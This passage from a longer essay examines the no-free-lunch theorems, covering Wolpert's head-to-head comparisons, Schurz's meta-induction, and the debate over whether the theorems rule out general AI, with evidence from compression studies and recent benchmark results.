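Under the theorems, two algorithms have the same average performance, but they can still differ when compared function by function. When a 1 on the first sample earned two points and a 1 on the second earned one, algorithms B and C had the same total, but C beat B by exactly one point on two functions, while B never beat C by exactly one. Wolpert counts this kind of difference as a free lunch and speculates that it might eventually explain why people should prefer cross-validation to anti-cross-validation. The imbalance in Sterkenburg and Grünwald's bounds is one such difference.

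Schurz's proposed solution to Hume's problem also relies on head-to-head comparison. Thorn and Psillos (2023), in *Introduction to the Special Issue*, trace it to Hans Reichenbach, who argued that induction will do at least as well as any other method whether or not nature is uniform. But a clairvoyant could succeed where induction fails. Schurz therefore applies induction to the predictors themselves, so that someone using his method would start to follow a clairvoyant who kept being right.

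Bakshi (2025), in *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*, describes the meta-inductivist's prediction rule. In each round, several methods predict a number between 0 and 1, and the meta-inductivist can see their predictions and past results. The meta-inductivist weights each method by how much its success rate exceeds the meta-inductivist's own, gives zero weight to methods that do no better, and then predicts the weighted average of the methods' predictions.

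For every possible sequence of events, the meta-inductivist's success rate trails the best method's by at most √(m/n) after n rounds, where m depends on the number of methods. If m is 10, the gap is at most 0.1 after 1,000 rounds and 0.01 after 100,000. The proof requires a convex loss function, meaning one for which the loss from an average of two predictions is never more than the average of their losses.

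This does not contradict the no-free-lunch theorem. Schurz explains that the uniform prior assigns a total probability of zero to the infinite sequences on which meta-induction does better than inferior methods in the long run. There are still uncountably many such sequences, and he argues that they are the only ones on which intelligent prediction can succeed. In the short run, meta-induction may do slightly worse than the best method, but it does well in regular environments and avoids heavy losses in irregular ones.

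Wolpert uses the compensating prior to argue that meta-induction can fail even when another method succeeds. Schurz accepts the example but replies that cross-validation fails there because it has no access to the predictions of anti-cross-validation. A meta-inductivist with access would see those predictions keep succeeding and begin to follow them.

Wolpert's other objection is that even a genuine head-to-head advantage gives no reason to prefer an algorithm. In conventional Bayesian decision theory, one calculates each option's expected loss separately and chooses the option with the lowest. Suppose A beats B by nine points on one function and loses by one point on each of nine others, with all ten equally likely. The expected difference is zero, so a Bayesian is indifferent. Someone who wants to minimize their maximum regret will choose A, which never trails by more than one point. Wolpert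 also considers the guarantee weak for real science, where researchers compare only a few theories at a time and seldom switch between them.

Wolpert is right about the Bayesian, but a Bayesian needs a prior to calculate anything, and Schurz's guarantee is meant for people who do not have one. The guarantee is also of some use to people who have a prior, because it holds for every sequence, and so the expected shortfall is at most √(m/n) under any prior.

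Bakshi accepts the guarantee but questions Schurz's use of it to justify ordinary induction. Schurz adds that inductive methods have the best record so far, so meta-induction favors them. But other methods have exactly the same record, such as one that has agreed with induction on every case until today and will differ from it tomorrow. Meta-induction gives both the same weight. Schurz would exclude such methods as too complex, but Bakshi replies that preferring simple methods is itself an assumption about the world.

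## Do the theorems rule out general AI?

Wolpert does not discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI) in his 2012 essay, but others have applied the theorems to it. AGI usually means AI that can handle about as wide a range of tasks as people can. In a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, wrote that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He said "we know this for a fact" from the no-free-lunch theorem, since no algorithm can beat chance across all possible problems. On this view, human intelligence is specialized in being human, just as an octopus's is in being an octopus.

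Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) quoted the passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He answered that some methods are more general than others in any world with patterns. One of his examples is Laplace's rule of succession, which predicts the tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. After M heads and N tails, it gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). The table compares it with two fixed predictions over 1,000 tosses. Scores are in bits, and a lower total is better. A prediction of 1/2 adds one bit per toss.

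| Probability given to heads | 500 heads | 730 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Always 0.73 | 1,172 | 841 |
| Laplace's rule | 1,005 | 846 |

Laplace's rule comes within 5 bits of the right specialist in both cases. But a predictor's probabilities for all possible sequences add up to 1, so it can give some sequences more probability only by giving others less. Nearly all possible sequences have about as many heads as tails, and the rule loses a few bits on each of these while gaining many on the rest.

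A person is even more general than Laplace's rule. If the tosses go heads, tails, tails over and over, Laplace's rule settles on a probability of 1/3 for heads, while a person soon predicts every toss. Yudkowsky agrees that humans are not absolutely general and would fail in a universe where the past was no guide to the future. Humans can work on the Moon because induction still holds there.

### The dispute over "general"

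In December 2025, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was then leaving Meta, revived the argument by saying on a podcast that general intelligence is an illusion. In remarks quoted in Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025), he says that people think of themselves as general only because the problems they can grasp are the ones they can think of.

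Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialize somewhat in the problems it learns from. But a general architecture can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and Hassabis thinks human brains and today's large AI models come close to this.

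In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., February 2026), LeCun and three co-authors argue that the no-free-lunch theorem rules out AGI if it is defined as covering every computable task, because no single algorithm works best on every problem. A definition covering only what humans can do avoids this problem, but they think it should not be called "general" because human abilities are limited. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest human chess player ever, yet it is not hard to write a program that plays far better. They would replace AGI as a goal with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that could learn to outdo people at anything people do and could also learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They would measure it by how fast it learns.

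Goldfeder and colleagues expect specialized AI systems to outperform general ones, so they would use different systems for folding proteins and folding laundry. Their main example is DeepMind's AlphaFold, which greatly improved protein structure prediction by concentrating on that one task. They make an exception for a system that specializes internally, for instance by sending each request to a suitable part of the model.

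In reply to Hassabis, they say that humans are neither general nor universal. Even if the brain is roughly a universal computer, which they doubt, its limited memory, time and attention let it handle only a tiny share of all possible problems. People don't notice the rest because they can't perceive their blind spots.

Hassabis's claim is too strong if it is about learning from data alone. A universal computer can run any program, but someone has to supply the program. By Putnam's argument, every computable predictor fails to learn some computable pattern, however much time, memory and data it has.

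The reply to Hassabis doesn't settle much either, because a tiny share of all possible problems could still include everything anyone wants done. The paper's table of seven definitions of AGI also relies little on the theorem. Goldfeder and colleagues reject only two of the seven as unfeasible, in both cases because resources are finite. They reject four others, including Hassabis's own ("pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do"), as not truly general. That is an objection to the name and gives no reason to think that nobody can build the system.

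### Generalists and specialists under the formula

In Wolpert's formula, an algorithm's performance is the inner product of its scores and the prior. The theorem fixes the sum of the scores but not which functions get the high ones. It therefore rules out an algorithm that beats all others on every function, but does not rule out one that does well on every function that has a substantial probability under the prior.

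The eight functions on the points a, b and c provide an example. Algorithm A samples a and then b, and B samples b and then c. Let D be the algorithm that samples a and then c. As before, an algorithm succeeds if it finds a 1.

| Functions, equally likely | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 001 and 011 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 and 110 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 010 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| All eight | 6/8 | 6/8 | 6/8 |

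B is the specialist for the first row and A for the second, and D does as well as each of them on its row. In exchange, D fails on 010, where A and B succeed. If 010 never comes up, D's generality is no disadvantage.

If 010 does come up, no algorithm can succeed on all of 001, 010 and 100 with two samples, because it may find two 0s and have no sample left for the third point. Specialists then have an advantage that no generalist can match, unless the generalist knows which kind of problem it has. For example, a generalist that is told the 1 is at b can sample b first. In practice, a person who asks for folded laundry has already told the system that the task is not protein folding. Goldfeder and colleagues allow this exception, and it applies widely, since a single system can take many kinds of request and treat each differently.

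The theorem applies equally to specialized and general systems. AlphaFold does no better than guessing when its performance is averaged over every possible function from protein sequences to structures. It works because real proteins follow regularities that suit it, and a general system could use the same regularities.

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) reaches a conclusion close to Wolpert's. It defines generality as an agent's expected performance over a stated distribution of tasks, within stated limits on resources. This is Wolpert's inner product with tasks in place of functions. The paper concludes that a claim of AGI with no distribution attached is undefined rather than false. It also proves that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can make an agent lose its AGI status, but this can happen only if the definition sets a pass mark. If scores run from 0 to 1, moving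 1 per cent of the probability to other tasks changes the average score by at most 0.01.

### The argument from finite energy

Goldfeder and colleagues present a second argument as a restatement of the theorem. If a system divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks, each task's share approaches zero, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks will do better.

This argument about energy is separate from the theorem, which counts only samples of the objective function. All algorithms would still tie if energy were unlimited. The proofs they cite that planning can become intractable in the worst case are also separate, because they concern computing time. How much those proofs matter depends on how often real problems resemble the worst case.

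The energy argument also assumes that every task needs its own share of energy. But someone who learns long multiplication can multiply any of infinitely many pairs of numbers without studying each pair. When tasks have something in common, energy spent on one also helps with the others. A general system may also have more energy to spend, since all its uses help fund it. The argument is stronger for tasks that compete. Goldfeder and colleagues point to negative transfer, in which training one model on several tasks makes it worse at some of them.

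Ebtekar and colleagues consider the opposite case, in which computing power is unlimited. They give their version of Solomonoff induction access to a stored copy of everything available to its designer, such as the World Wide Web. If that copy includes a specialist's code, their theorem implies that the specialist has no large advantage left. So among methods that anyone could obtain, a specialist's lasting advantage comes from limits on computing power. They do not work out how large that advantage is for real machines.

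### How much structure real tasks share

Whether one practical system can do well on all the tasks people want done depends largely on how much those tasks have in common. The main study of this is *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* by Micah Goldblum and colleagues (2023), which Ebtekar and colleagues criticize. It deals with learning, not search, and measures structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of data. Almost all strings have close to the maximum complexity. At most one in 2^99 has a program at least 100 bits shorter than the string itself.

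This also limits how much performance an algorithm must give up to be general. A function with values of 0 and 1 is a string of bits, so at most one such function in 2^99 is compressible by 100 bits or more. If an algorithm gained a full point on every one of these, the theorem would require it to lose the same total on the others, which is about 2^-99 of a point each on average.

Real data are among the exceptions. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of two standard image datasets and a range of tabular datasets. In most cases, the compressed labels and the network together took up far less space than the uncompressed labels. This would be almost impossible if the labels were random.

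Labels that are not random could still have a different structure in every field. Another experiment by Goldblum and colleagues tests more directly whether fields share structure. They took tables on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, turned each row into an image with one pixel per column, and trained a network designed for photographs on these images. Neighbouring pixels had no relation to each other, so the network's built-in assumptions about images did not help. The network still predicted new cases well, and a bound based only on the simplicity of the trained network accounted for most of its accuracy. This shows that a preference for simple patterns carries over from photographs to tables, though a method designed for tables might still predict better.

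Language models have a similar preference. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, gave exponentially lower probability to number sequences that needed longer formulas, and larger versions favored simple sequences more strongly. Even GPT-2 models with random, untrained parameters produced repetitive sequences far more often than chance would, so part of the preference comes from the network's design.

Goldblum and colleagues also built a learner that serves as D. They combined two image networks, a small one that does better on small datasets and a large one that does better on big datasets, and penalized use of the large one. The combination did well on both kinds of dataset.

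They conclude that the no-free-lunch theorems should play no part in discussions of how to build models. But their argument has the form Wolpert asks for, since they describe the distribution of real problems and then show that their algorithms fit it.

A later paper, *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025), includes a theorem similar to no free lunch for the internal representations that networks learn. But it also shows that if simple tasks are even slightly more common than complicated ones, training on many tasks at once can lead a network to recover the hidden factors that generate its data, up to simple transformations. A small departure from the uniform prior may therefore be enough, provided it is in the right direction.

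On the other side, *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) reports real tasks for which the usual networks' preference for simplicity is not the best one, although it is very effective on average. The preference depends partly on the activation function, the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input. A designer can therefore adjust it, but there may be no single setting that suits every task. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) questions the explanation itself, because simplicity depends on the language of description, and one then has to explain why the world is simple in the terms a network uses.

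Current models provide a more direct, if rougher, test of breadth. In the Remote Labor Index, AI agents attempt real freelance projects, and the score is the share of projects on which their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. Claude Fable 5.2, a general-purpose model that Anthropic released in November 2026, scored 41.3 per cent, according to its product page. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, scored 17.9 per cent, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8 per cent.

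The same page reports results on tasks similar to folding proteins and folding laundry. Claude Mythos 5.2, a related model with restricted access, scored 85.1 per cent on designing proteins that bind to a target. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 per cent on a simulated robotics test, up from 27.6 per cent for Fable 5.1. Anthropic compares these models only with other general models, so the figures do not show whether a specialist would do better. But the new generation beat the previous one on every benchmark in the table, from coding to reading charts, so gains on some benchmarks did not bring losses on others. By the theorem, the corresponding losses must fall on functions outside the table. The results are better evidence of breadth than of shared structure, because a developer can also achieve breadth by training for each kind of work separately.

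### The converse error

Refuting the argument against general AI does not show that general AI can be built. AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk to newcomers, points out that AGI has to perform well only in our universe, whose laws provide a great deal of structure. That is a good answer to the claim that the theorems make AGI impossible. The site adds that the theorems will not stop artificial systems from exploiting this structure much more effectively than humans do. That is true, but whether anyone can build such systems, and how soon, depends on data, computing power and methods, none of which appear in the proofs.

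A stronger theorem might also turn out to be true. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* raises the possibility that generalizing is very hard even if a system only has to perform well in most environments. It dismisses the existing theorems as uninteresting for AI because they concern performance in all environments, which nobody needs.

The theorems also have no implications for safety. Someone who fully accepts the case against generality can still worry about AI, since Goldfeder and colleagues themselves expect specialized systems to be extremely powerful. Wolpert's framework takes the objective function as given, so an algorithm that fits its problems well will find high values of that function whether or not those values are good for anyone.
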